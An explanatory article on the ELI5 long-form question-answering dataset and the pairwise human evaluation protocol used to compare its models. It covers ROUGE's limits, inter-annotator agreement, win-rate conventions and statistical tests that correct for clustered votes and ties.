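# Pairwise Human Judgement of Long-Form Answers: The ELI5 Evaluation Protocol and Its Use to Compare Text-Generation Models

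## Long-form questions and the ELI5 dataset

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open-ended question with one or more paragraphs of text. Researchers often evaluate systems for this task by pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. An early use of this method was with ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", whose members ask for explanations in very simple language. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) described how they built the dataset and reported an evaluation in which paid judges chose between different systems' answers.

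ELI5 answers need human judges because two good answers to the same question can cover different material. One question in the dataset is "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The 327-word human answer first corrects the question, since jellyfish do have a rough nervous system, and then discusses their short lives and watery bodies. Another answer of the same length could instead describe the ring of nerve cells around the rim of a jellyfish's bell and how the animal senses light, and it would be just as good, perhaps better.

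Datasets with short answers mostly avoid this problem because a computer can match a system's answer against a key. Answers average 3.2 words in SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, and 2.0 words in the quiz dataset TriviaQA. ELI5 answers average 130 words. The most common question word in ELI5 is "why", at 44.8%, followed by "how" at 27.1%, and many askers add a paragraph saying which part of the topic puzzles them. Adding more answers to the key would help only a little. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, counted about twelve acceptable human answers per question in the version they used, and a question like "What causes traffic?" has more than twelve.

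### How the dataset was built

Fan and colleagues took threads from the forum up to July 2018 and filtered them by votes. They kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers each had at least two more upvotes than downvotes, which left 272,000 questions. This low threshold ensures little more than that somebody other than the author read the thread and approved of it.

For each question, the highest-scoring answer became the reference answer, the human-written standard for machine answers. In 63% of threads, at least one other answer also passed the vote threshold, so the reference is often not the only answer that readers liked.

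The authors then looked for source material that a system could draw on. Early experiments with Wikipedia gave poor results because it covered too few of the topics, so they turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each question they retrieved the 100 most relevant pages, excluding Reddit itself. These averaged about 212,000 words per question, far more than the models of 2019 could read. To shorten this material, they split the pages into sentences and ranked the sentences by TF-IDF similarity to the question, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. They joined the 15 best passages, each with one sentence of context on either side, into a "support document" of about 858 words.

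They used TF-IDF again to divide the questions into 237,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing, picking the validation and test questions from those with no close neighbour elsewhere in the dataset. (Krishna and colleagues later found that many paraphrases had slipped through.)

The authors read 500 random question-answer pairs along with their support documents, and judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. Among those that didn't, one told a person who asked why everything sometimes looks very bright for a moment that it was time to see a doctor. Another recommended an Arthur C. Clarke novel to someone who asked what a trip through Jupiter would be like. Of the support documents, 92% held something relevant, but only 65% contained the answer.

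So the reference is a popular answer that is usually right. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, cautions on its ELI5 page that the answers are the opinions of Reddit users and not a ground truth. A judge who prefers a machine's answer to the reference is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### ROUGE and its limits

A quick way to compare a machine's answer with a reference is to count the words they share. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores that do this. Lin (2004) presented it at a workshop on text summarization as a way to score a machine's summary by its overlap with summaries that people wrote.

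Work on ELI5 uses three ROUGE metrics. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing any of these values by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the machine's text gives precision. Fan and colleagues reported F1, which combines the two.

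Lin's slides have an example that shows both how the scores work and what they miss. Let the reference be "police killed the gunman", and score two other sentences against it:

| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| police kill the gunman | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| the gunman kill police | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |

Both sentences share "police", "the" and "gunman" with the reference, and both share the word pair "the gunman". ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 therefore give them equal marks, although in one of them the wrong person is dead. ROUGE-L does separate them, because it is sensitive to order. (All the sentences have four words, so recall, precision and F1 come out the same.)

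It is just as easy to produce a sensible answer that scores badly. For example, the sentence "A loose net of nerves does the work" scores zero on all three measures against the reference "Jellyfish have no brain".

ROUGE's reliance on word overlap does limited harm in summarization, because a summary has to cover the same source as the reference and tends to reuse its words. Good answers to an ELI5 question can differ widely in content, which makes the scores in the 2019 paper look odd. A language model, which writes its answer word by word, averaged 26.4 on ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), although its reply to the jellyfish question included the lines "They can not move. They move." An extractive system, which copies whole sentences from the support document, averaged 23.5. Fan and colleagues concluded that ROUGE could rank systems of the same general design, but could not compare a system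 that writes its own text with one that copies. Krishna and colleagues went further and rejected ROUGE-L as a measure of quality on this dataset.

Some later work has replaced ROUGE with a check on content. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) scores ELI5 answers by claim recall, the share of individual claims in the reference that a language model judges to follow from the machine's answer. This handles paraphrase, but a good answer still loses marks if it makes different points from the reference.

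### Asking people

Researchers can ask people to judge answers instead of scoring them against an answer key. Two methods are common: a judge can rate one answer at a time, typically on a five-point scale, or see two answers and choose between them. Fan and colleagues used the first method for fluency, with ratings from "very poorly written" to "easily readable". *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) also distinguishes pairwise preferences from grading single answers, but for websites that AI systems build.

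The usual reason for preferring pairwise choices to ratings is that judges don't need to share a scale. If a strict judge gives two answers a 2 and a 3, and a lenient judge gives them a 4 and a 5, the judges still agree about which answer is better, and a pairwise comparison records that agreement. A choice can also reveal a small difference between two answers that would both have received a 4.

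A pairwise choice does not show how good either answer is, because the winner may be excellent or only the less bad of two wrong answers. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from one pair for two systems to ten for five. The format is still widely used, and Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human pairwise judgements of long-form answers.

The standard summary of such judgements is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer. It is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted, because the same votes can put a system below or above 50%. Suppose judges compare systems A and B 200 times, choosing A 90 times and B 70 times and calling 40 a tie. A's win rate is 45% (90/200) if ties count as comparisons that A failed to win, about 56% (90/160) if ties are dropped, and 55% (110/200) if each tie counts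 as half a win.

The results also depend on who the judges are. Most studies that follow ELI5's protocol use crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks through an online platform and usually have no expertise in the subject of the question. If several crowdworkers judge the same pair of answers, researchers can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often judges give the same verdict.

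Raw agreement flatters the judges, because two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Write P for the share of judge pairs that agree and Pe for the share one would expect by chance, given how often each verdict occurs overall. Then

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

For example, suppose three crowdworkers each judge the same ten comparisons between systems A and B. They are unanimous on six and split two to one on the other four. All three pairs of judges agree in a unanimous comparison, but only one pair agrees in a split one, so P = (6 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 30 = 0.73. If the 30 votes divide evenly between A and B, then Pe = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ = 0.23 / 0.5, or about 0.47.

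If A instead wins all ten comparisons, with six still unanimous and four still split, it gets 26 of the 30 votes. P is still 0.73, but chance agreement rises to 0.77, because judges who mostly vote for A will often agree by accident, and κ drops to −0.15. A low kappa can therefore mean that the judges were guessing, or that one system was so much better that there was little disagreement left to measure. The win rate can help distinguish between the two.

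### What became of ELI5

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) soon reused the dataset, without the human judges, as one of eleven in a benchmark for tasks that require looking things up. It tied all eleven to a single snapshot of Wikipedia from August 2019, and so set aside the web pages that Fan and colleagues had collected because Wikipedia was insufficient.

Petroni and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether any of four Wikipedia passages contained enough evidence to answer each question. They found evidence for 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions. Agreement between workers was very low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.1. The benchmark scores ELI5 answers by ROUGE-L, so for several years the public leaderboard for long-form answers ranked systems by word overlap.

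The original dataset is no longer available on Hugging Face, its usual source. The version there did not store the Reddit text but came with a script that rebuilt the dataset from the archives of Pushshift, an outside service that collected Reddit posts. In April 2023 Reddit announced restrictions on its API, which other programs use to fetch its data, and according to the volunteer group Archive Team, it banned Pushshift on 1 May. The new terms also forbade training AI models on users' posts without the rightsholders' permission, according to The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine*. The script then failed because the archive files were gone, as albertvillanova reported in *Not Found 404 error* on the dataset's discussion page, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset. Anyone who tries to load it now gets an error message describing it as "defunct".

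Copies of the dataset survive, however. In April 2025, *kilt_tasks*, Meta's upload of the KILT data to Hugging Face, still had an ELI5 folder. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) drew a random sample of 15,000 questions from another copy on the same site, which holds 325,475 training samples. The reported sizes are easy to confuse. The 2019 paper gives 272,000 questions for the whole dataset, while Hugging Face lists 272,634 for the training set alone, from a later build that runs into 2019. KILT has the same training questions.

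The right to use ELI5's text is uncertain. The official code for recreating the dataset has a permissive BSD licence, but *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) notes that this licence is for the software, while the data come from Reddit and Common Crawl. Hugging Face describes the legal status of the underlying Reddit archives as unclear.

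## The original 2019 study: what judges were asked and what they chose

Fan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how fluent an answer was, say whether an answer was correct, and choose between two answers to the same question. Three different people did each assessment. The researchers used the same questions for every system and left out any question shorter than five words. In the pairwise comparisons, judges preferred one model's answers to another's even though the other model was accurate about twice as often.

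### The five sources of answers

The answers came from Reddit and from four models:

- The human reference is the highest-voted Reddit answer.
- The extractive model picks about five sentences from the support document and returns them in their original order. It builds on BidAF, an earlier model that finds the part of a text that answers a question.
- The standard sequence-to-sequence model has one part that reads the input and another that writes the answer. It learns only from examples of answers.
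- The multi-task model has the same design, but its training also included other tasks, such as reproducing the question or the support document and filling in missing words.
- The language model treats the question, the support document and the answer as one continuous text, and predicts each word from the words before it.

The last three models generate their own text, and Fan and colleagues set them to produce between 200 and 500 words. The reference answers average 130 words.

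None of these models was good by current standards, so a judge comparing the two best often had to choose between two bad answers. The appendix has random samples from both. The multi-task model's answer about why stomachs growl correctly mentions muscle contractions, then adds "They are contracting, but not contracting, so they aren't contracting", and ends with a claim to be a gastroenterologist. For a question about why skin turns paler when pressed, the extractive model returns sentences that seem to come from reviews of face powder, including "the shade Sunkissed is perfect for the lighter skin wearers".

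### Fluency

The first task produced 500 evaluations on a five-point scale. Human answers scored highest. The multi-task and extractive models came next with similar scores, and the standard sequence-to-sequence model and the language model scored lowest. The extractive model scored lower than the human answers even though people wrote all of its sentences, probably because it joins unrelated sentences.

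To check these ratings, Fan and colleagues ran the task three times on different days, with the same 100 question-answer pairs, and found little variation in the results. They also measured agreement between the three judges, after grouping the five-point ratings into three categories: positive (4 or 5), neutral (3) and negative (1 or 2). All three judges chose the same category about 60% of the time for most systems, and almost 80% of the time for the language model, whose text was bad enough that few people disagreed about it. At least two of the three judges agreed almost 100% of the time.

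The last figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If three judges choose at random among three categories, all three differ in only 6 of the 27 equally likely outcomes, so at least two agree 78% of the time. The 60% figure is better evidence, since judges choosing at random would all agree only 11% of the time (3/27).

Even 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how the ratings were spread. If all three judges agree on 60% of answers and exactly two agree on the rest, then 73% of judge pairs agree (0.6 + 0.4/3). With ratings spread evenly over the three categories, chance agreement is 33% and Fleiss' kappa is a respectable 0.6. If instead 85% of ratings were positive, 10% neutral and 5% negative, chance agreement is also about 73% and kappa is about zero. The judges would agree that the answers were generally readable, but there would be no sign that they could tell which were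 more readable.

### Correctness

For the second task, crowdworkers saw a question and an answer, but not the support document, and said whether the answer was correct, again in 500 evaluations. They called the human answers correct far more often than any model's. They almost never called the language model's answers correct, and they accepted slightly more answers from the extractive model than from the multi-task model.

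Fan and colleagues also tried adding a third option, "I don't know", and found that workers chose it only around 8% of the time. This is surprisingly low, given that the questions cover everything from discrete mathematics to Canadian monetary history and the workers had no sources. Most of the answers may have been so bad that anyone could reject them. But a worker's willingness to give a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right, and the researchers' own check suggests that many verdicts were wrong.

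For that check, the authors evaluated 100 answers themselves, using the support documents. They judged 40% of the extractive answers accurate, similar to the crowdworkers' figure, but only 19% of the multi-task answers fully accurate. They explained that the multi-task model could answer the question and still produce a sentence with a false statement in it, while the extractive model copied sentences that people had written. The multi-task answers were more often relevant to the question, at 84% against 68% for the extractive ones. The extractive model can only use what is in the support document, so its answer is off topic whenever the document is.

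The researchers were grading their own systems, but the accuracy result went against the multi-task model, which they had proposed as their best, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A more serious concern is that "fully accurate" is a harder standard for long answers, because a 200-word answer has more chances to contain a mistake than five copied sentences do.

### Preference

In the third task, crowdworkers saw a question with answers from two of the five sources and decided which they preferred "while considering readability and accuracy". There were 1,000 of these evaluations. Five sources make ten possible pairs, and the text of the paper establishes the following about how often judges preferred the source on the left to the one at the top:

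| | Multi-task | Extractive | Standard sequence-to-sequence | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reference | at least 85.5% | at least 85.5% | at least 85.5% | at least 91% |
| Multi-task | | 57% | preferred | at least 91% |
| Extractive | | | preferred | at least 91% |
| Standard sequence-to-sequence | | | | at least 91% |

Fan and colleagues reported that all the differences were statistically significant in a two-tailed binomial test, which is used to check whether a win rate is further from 50% than chance alone would likely produce.

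Judges clearly preferred the human answers. The paper's abstract gives the figure for the best model as "over 86%", slightly higher than the minimum in the results. Still, machine answers won up to about one comparison in seven. Some of those wins may be due more to the Reddit answers than to the models, since some of the reference answers don't properly answer the question.

The judges' ranking of the models contradicted the automatic scores. The multi-task model came first both with judges and on ROUGE-1, but the extractive model, which judges put second, came last of the four on ROUGE-1. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is better when lower, was also misleading. The language model had a perplexity of 33.9, against 55.1 for the standard sequence-to-sequence model, but judges thought its answers were worse at least 91% of the time.

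One automatic score, ROUGE-20%, did better, ranking three models in the same order as the judges. Each model receives the question and the first 80% of the reference answer, and the score measures the overlap between its continuation and the real ending. The multi-task model scored 37.2, the standard sequence-to-sequence model 32.7 and the language model 26.3. Fan and colleagues recommended the measure because of this agreement. But three models are a weak test, since a random ordering would match the judges' one time in six. ROUGE-20% also cannot score extractive models.

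### Why judges preferred the less accurate model

Judges were supposed to consider readability and accuracy. They preferred the multi-task model to the extractive model in 57% of comparisons, although the authors found the multi-task model's answers fully accurate less than half as often. The two models had similar fluency ratings, so even judges who gave more weight to readability than to accuracy should not have had much reason to prefer the multi-task model.

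Relevance favours the multi-task model and could account for the whole result. Suppose judges care about only one property, pick the answer that has it when the other doesn't, and otherwise choose at random. A system's expected win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between its share of answers with that property and the other system's share. If the property is accuracy, the multi-task model should win 50 + (19 − 40)/2 = 39.5% of comparisons. If it is relevance, the model should win 50 + (84 − 68)/2 = 58%, which is close to the actual figure of 57%.

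What about judges who care about both? If every accurate answer was also relevant, the authors' figures divide the answers like this:

| | Fully accurate | Relevant but not fully accurate | Not relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Multi-task | 19% | 65% | 16% |

Suppose a judge could recognise accurate answers, preferred them to merely relevant ones, preferred relevant answers to irrelevant ones, and chose at random between two answers in the same category. If the quality of one model's answer is independent of the other's, this judge would choose the multi-task model about 48% of the time, slightly favouring the extractive model.

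The close match between 58% and 57% doesn't prove that judges looked only at relevance. The accuracy and relevance figures come from a small sample, and other combinations of motives would give a similar win rate. Judges may have cared about accuracy but been unable to detect errors. The correctness task offers some evidence for this, because crowdworkers thought the multi-task model was only slightly less accurate than the extractive one. Their figure for the extractive model was close to the authors' 40%, so they must have accepted well over 19% of the multi-task answers. If judges believed the two models were about equally accurate, they could have followed their instructions and still chosen the multi-task model for staying on topic.

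Fan and colleagues' example question, "Why do TV shows hide logos?", shows what such a choice might look like. The reference answer explains that a show won't advertise a company for free, and that some companies don't want their brand associated with the show. The extractive answer begins by saying that the reason is complicated but mostly about money, which is correct but incomplete. It then turns to logos that make websites look trustworthy, and to Disney's plans for a streaming service. The multi-task answer is about television and payment throughout, but it is nonsense, with claims such as "you're paying to have the show shown for free". Judges should choose the extractive answer if they want a true statement, but they might well choose the multi-task answer if they want a reply to the question.

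Separate questions about readability, accuracy and relevance could have shown which of these the judges were responding to. A single question that combines the criteria gives one number, which is the same whether judges ignored accuracy or tried to assess it and failed. New instructions might fix the first problem, but the second calls for judges who have sources or know the subject. The abstract says that human evaluations show the multi-task model outperforming the extractive one. That is true of preference, but people also evaluated accuracy, and those evaluations favoured the extractive model.

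This kind of conflict still occurs with much better systems. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes an entry in TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations. In a first batch of topics, assessors strongly preferred a system that covered fewer points on a checklist to one that covered more. Readability may explain the preference, since the preferred system's answers were easier to read on every topic. However, the preference was not reliably stronger on topics where the readability gap was larger (a rank correlation of 0.27 over 17 topics, p = 0.30). Answer length did not predict the preference either, and differences in structure, tone or the handling of uncertainty could also have been responsible. In a second batch the preference was reversed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

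Some later work on long answers divides the judgement into separate criteria. *ASQA* (2022), a dataset of ambiguous questions that need long answers, has annotators compare each pair of answers separately on comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. Another check counts how many possible readings of the question an answer covers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) goes further and encourages researchers to move away from a single "overall score" towards separate evaluations of aspects such as factuality and completeness.

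Asking judges for an overall preference has some merit, because a person who trusts one of two answers has already combined the criteria somehow. A study that measures only separate aspects leaves someone else to decide how much each should count. *ASQA* uses both kinds of question, which means more work for the annotators.

### What the paper does not specify

Fan and colleagues describe the preference study's procedure in one sentence, so anyone repeating the study has to guess at much of it. They don't say how judges were to weigh readability against accuracy when the two conflicted, or whether judges could call a tie. The multi-task model won 57% of its comparisons with the extractive model, but the other 43% may include ties.

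The 2019 paper also does not explain how the order of the two answers was decided. People may favour an answer because of its position, so if one model's answers always came first, this could account for part of a narrow lead like 57%. The order may well have been randomised, which is the usual remedy.

The number of judgements behind each percentage is also unclear. The 1,000 evaluations could be the total for all ten pairs of sources or the number for each pair. Since three people made each assessment, 1,000 could also be the number of individual votes or the number of comparisons, with three votes each. A single pair could therefore have had as few as about 33 comparisons or as many as 1,000, and the binomial test gives very different results for those two numbers.

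Judging by the reported percentages, the 1,000 comparisons were probably made for each pair of sources, and the 100 answers in the accuracy check were probably read for each system. If 1,000 comparisons had been divided evenly among all the pairs, each pair would have received 100 votes, or 300 with three votes per comparison. No whole number of votes out of 100 or 300 gives 85.5%, but 855 out of 1,000 does. Similarly, the accuracy check could not have produced 19% if 100 answers were divided evenly among two, three, four or five systems, but it could have if 100 were read from each. This reasoning assumes that the percentages are exact to the last digit and that no ties were dropped.

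It is also unknown how the three votes on each comparison were combined. The win rate could be the share of all votes a system received, or the share of comparisons in which a majority chose it. The two can differ quite a lot. If each judge independently has a 57% chance of choosing the multi-task model, a majority of three will choose it 60% of the time. If that chance is 85.5%, the majority figure is 94%.

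Perhaps the most important omission is an agreement figure for preferences, since the one for fluency doesn't measure how consistently people chose between answers. A 57% preference for the multi-task model could mean that all three judges always agree and that it has the better answer to 57% of the questions, which would suggest that each model is good at different questions. It could also mean that every comparison is close to a coin toss, with each judge slightly more likely to pick the multi-task model. All three would then agree about 26% of the time, which would suggest that people can hardly tell the models apart.

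Other researchers were reporting such details at the time. *Conversing by Reading* (2019), a study of systems that consult web text during a conversation, came out a month before the ELI5 paper and also had crowdworkers compare outputs in pairs. It used 1,000 conversations, with four judges for each pair of outputs. The judges assessed relevance and informativeness separately and could give a neutral response, and the outputs appeared in random order. Agreement was well short of perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, which the paper called "fair".

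The lead author of the ELI5 paper soon used the method again. In *Using Local Knowledge Graph Construction to Scale Seq2Seq Models to Multi-Document Inputs*, Fan, Gardent and colleagues (2019) tested a model that takes as input a condensed network of facts from the web pages instead of a support document. They compared it with the earlier multi-task model on 300 ELI5 test questions, with three judges per question, and standardised all answers at 150 words to reduce variance. Judges preferred the new model in 57.4% of evaluations (p = 0.003, two-tailed binomial test). The paper is clearer than the ELI5 paper about the number of questions and the length of the answers, but it describes the task even more briefly. Evaluators saw two answers and chose "the one they prefer", with no mention of readability or accuracy. Like the ELI5 paper, it doesn't report how often they agreed.

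## Testing whether a win rate differs from chance

When judges prefer one system's answers in 57% of comparisons, that system may be better, or the result may be due to chance. A two-tailed binomial test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a win rate at least this far from 50%. The result depends on the number of judgements and on whether they were independent. Fan and colleagues' 2019 study does not make either clear for its 57% result, so its claim of statistical significance is hard to check.

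### The binomial test

The test starts from the assumption that judges are equally likely to choose either system, so that each judgement is like a fair coin toss. The probability that a system wins exactly k of n judgements is then

P(k wins) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judgements out of n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over every result at least as far from n/2 as the actual one. A two-tailed test counts results in both directions, because the researchers would have reported a lopsided result whichever system it favoured.

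Suppose a system wins 8 of 10 comparisons. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 45 contain exactly 8 wins, 10 contain 9 and 1 contains 10. That makes 56, and another 56 contain 2 wins or fewer, so p = 112/1,024, or about 0.11. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so 8 wins out of 10 are not enough. (The p-value is not the probability that the systems are equally good. It is the probability of such a result if they are.)

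With more judgements, the normal curve gives almost the same answer with less work. If the systems are equal, a win rate from n judgements has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which is roughly how far it will typically stray from 50%. Dividing the lead by the standard error gives

z = (win rate − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

and p is below 0.05 when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a win rate of 57%, z is 0.14√n. The exact binomial test gives a p of about 0.00001 for 1,000 independent judgements, 0.02 for 300 and 0.19 for 100.

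The 2019 study may have collected 100, 300 or 1,000 votes on each pair, because the paper doesn't specify how its 1,000 evaluations were divided and counted. The reported percentages suggest 1,000 votes per pair, which would make the 57% result clearly significant. With 100 votes it would not be significant, and with 300 its significance would depend on whether the votes were independent.

A 57% win rate needs about 210 independent judgements to reach significance, and the paper does not establish whether the comparison had that many. We can't infer that it did from the reported significance, because that is the claim being checked.

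The p-value in the follow-up study with knowledge graphs is similarly puzzling. The study reported a 57.4% win rate and p = 0.003, from 300 questions with three judges each. At that win rate, p would be about 0.00001 with 900 independent votes and about 0.01 with 300. The reported value fits roughly 400 independent votes. Dropping ties or adjusting for correlation between votes on the same question could explain this.

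### Votes on the same question

Three votes on one question are not three independent pieces of evidence, because an answer that is clearly better will probably win all three. To see how much this matters, write σ² for the variance of a single vote and ρ for the correlation between two votes on the same question. The sum of m votes has a variance of mσ² from the votes themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because they tend to move together. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

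(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. It is 1 if the votes are unrelated, and m if the judges always agree, in which case three votes count as one. Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

A realistic value for ρ may be around 0.4. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared outputs from pairs of language models and agreed 70% of the time on average. If both systems win equally often and there are no ties, this is a Fleiss' kappa of 0.4, which is practically the same as ρ for verdicts with two options. The conversion is rough because these annotators could also call a tie. But *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a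 similar correlation of 0.37 between two experts.

With three judges per question and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, so 300 votes are worth only about 167 independent ones. For a 57% win rate, z falls from 2.42 to 1.81 and p rises from 0.02 to about 0.07. The table shows the effect for each possible size of the 2019 study:

| Votes on the pair | p if all votes are independent | p with three votes per question and ρ = 0.4 |
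| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

With 300 votes, the result is not significant if ρ is above roughly a quarter. Fan and colleagues did not report how often judges agreed on preferences, so ρ is unknown.

Extra judges on the same question soon add very little information. At ρ = 0.4, three votes are worth 1.7 independent ones, ten are worth 2.2, and no number of votes is worth more than 2.5 (1/ρ). A researcher with a budget for 300 votes who only wants to test a win rate should therefore collect one vote on each of 300 questions, although agreement between judges can't be measured from such data.

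Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on automatically graded benchmarks, where problems can be clustered as votes can. One benchmark consists of maths problems made by varying the details of templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The formula underestimated such increases by 13–21% because it ignores the small size of the pool from which the templates came. Once Qiu allowed for this, the predictions were nearly exact. ELI5 has 25,000 test questions, so a study that samples a few hundred of them can safely ignore the size of the pool.

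### Votes by the same judge

Votes can also be clustered by judge. If a crowdworker likes long answers and one system writes longer ones, that worker's votes will tend to favour the system with longer answers on every question. Even a weak correlation between a worker's votes matters when each worker judges many comparisons. Suppose ten workers judge 30 comparisons each and the correlation between votes by the same worker is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 300 votes give about as much information as 122 independent votes.

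Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They used existing human ratings to simulate two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested whether the difference was significant. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 simulated ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 if the simulation picked raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 if it kept the same raters throughout. In another dataset, comments were grouped into batches, and the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

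These were ratings of safety and toxicity, so the numbers may not apply to preferences between answers. Pandita and colleagues also recommend having more people rate each item. Many of their measures depend on the whole spread of opinion about an item, which a single vote can't show. A win rate is a simple average, and is more precise if the votes come from many questions and many people, so their recommendation doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to collect one vote per question.

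Clustering is not always a problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. Allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference, because users rarely submit the same prompt. But the calculation did not allow for correlation between votes by the same user.

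### How to correct for clustering

The simplest correction is to reduce the votes on each question to one majority verdict, then run the binomial test on the verdicts. Winning 57 of 100 verdicts gives p = 0.19, however many people voted. This works well if different people judge different questions, but it treats a 3–0 vote the same as a 2–1 vote. Boubdir and colleagues instead averaged the votes and called a comparison a tie if the average was too close to even.

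Another option is to resample whole questions. A computer draws 100 questions at random from the 100 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all three votes on each. It then calculates the win rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of these win rates is a confidence interval, and the result is significant if it excludes 50%. Resampling individual votes would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

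Clustered standard errors do much the same thing with a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for benchmarks with related questions. Applied to votes, the method scores each vote 1 if it favours system A and 0 if it favours B, then subtracts A's overall win rate from each score. It adds up the results within each question, squares these totals and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of votes.

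In the earlier example, three people judge ten comparisons and are unanimous on six. If each system wins three of the unanimous comparisons and two of the four split ones, the win rate is 50%. The votes' deviations from that rate then sum to 1.5 or −1.5 for a unanimous question and 0.5 or −0.5 for a split one. The sum of squares is 6 × 2.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 14.5, and the standard error is √14.5/30, or 12.7 percentage points. Treating all 30 votes as independent would give 9.1 points. The variance is 1.93 times as large with clustering, which matches the design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.467, where 0.467 is Fleiss' kappa for these votes.

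The correction can be much bigger. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Both resampling and clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. On a programming benchmark whose tasks come from a few software projects, they contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. A study with hundreds of questions has enough clusters, but one with three judges can't use these methods to correct for differences between judges.

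A mixed-effects model can handle questions and judges together. For preferences, it could take the form

log-odds that judge j chooses A on question i = β + uᵢ + vⱼ

where β is the overall preference for A, uᵢ is how far question i favours A, and vⱼ is how far judge j does. The model treats the u's and v's as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. The test is then whether β differs from zero. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend models of this kind for human evaluations. Fitting one requires the individual votes with a label for each judge, which is a reason to publish them. Software is not much of an obstacle, since packages such as *evalci* (2026) calculate clustered errors directly from tables of results.

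### Counting ties

In one comparison by Krishna and colleagues, between a model's answers and human references, the model had 29 wins, 138 losses and 36 ties. Its win rate depends on the rule for ties:

| Rule | Calculation | Model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties are a separate category | 29/203 | 14% |
| Drop ties | 29/167 | 17% |
| A tie is half a win | 47/203 | 23% |

The model clearly lost under all three rules, but a reader who compares 14% from one paper with 23% from another might think the second paper's model was better. Krishna and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting wins, losses and ties separately, so readers can apply a different rule.

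For significance, the usual approach is to drop the ties and test the rest. With W wins and L losses, the normal approximation is

z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

In the earlier example of 90 wins, 70 losses and 40 ties, z is 20/√160 = 1.58 and p is about 0.13 after a small-sample correction. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same z if the standard error accounts for tied scores varying less than wins or losses. Entering 110 wins out of 200 into a binomial test is wrong because it treats the ties as coin tosses, and entering 90 out of 200 is worse because it treats them as losses.

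Dropping ties loses information about the size of the difference. A system that wins 6 comparisons, loses 4 and ties 990 has the same 60% win rate as one that wins 600 and loses 400, but hardly anyone would notice a difference between the first system and its rival. Lee also drops ties and describes the resulting sample sizes as a best case, since ties are most common when two models are close.

A draw may not mean that two answers are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets from public voting sites, where 30–40% of comparisons were draws. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Skipping this step made the ratings 1–3% better at predicting the outcomes of comparisons. A draw may depend more on the question than on the models, for example if the question was so easy that any model could answer it.

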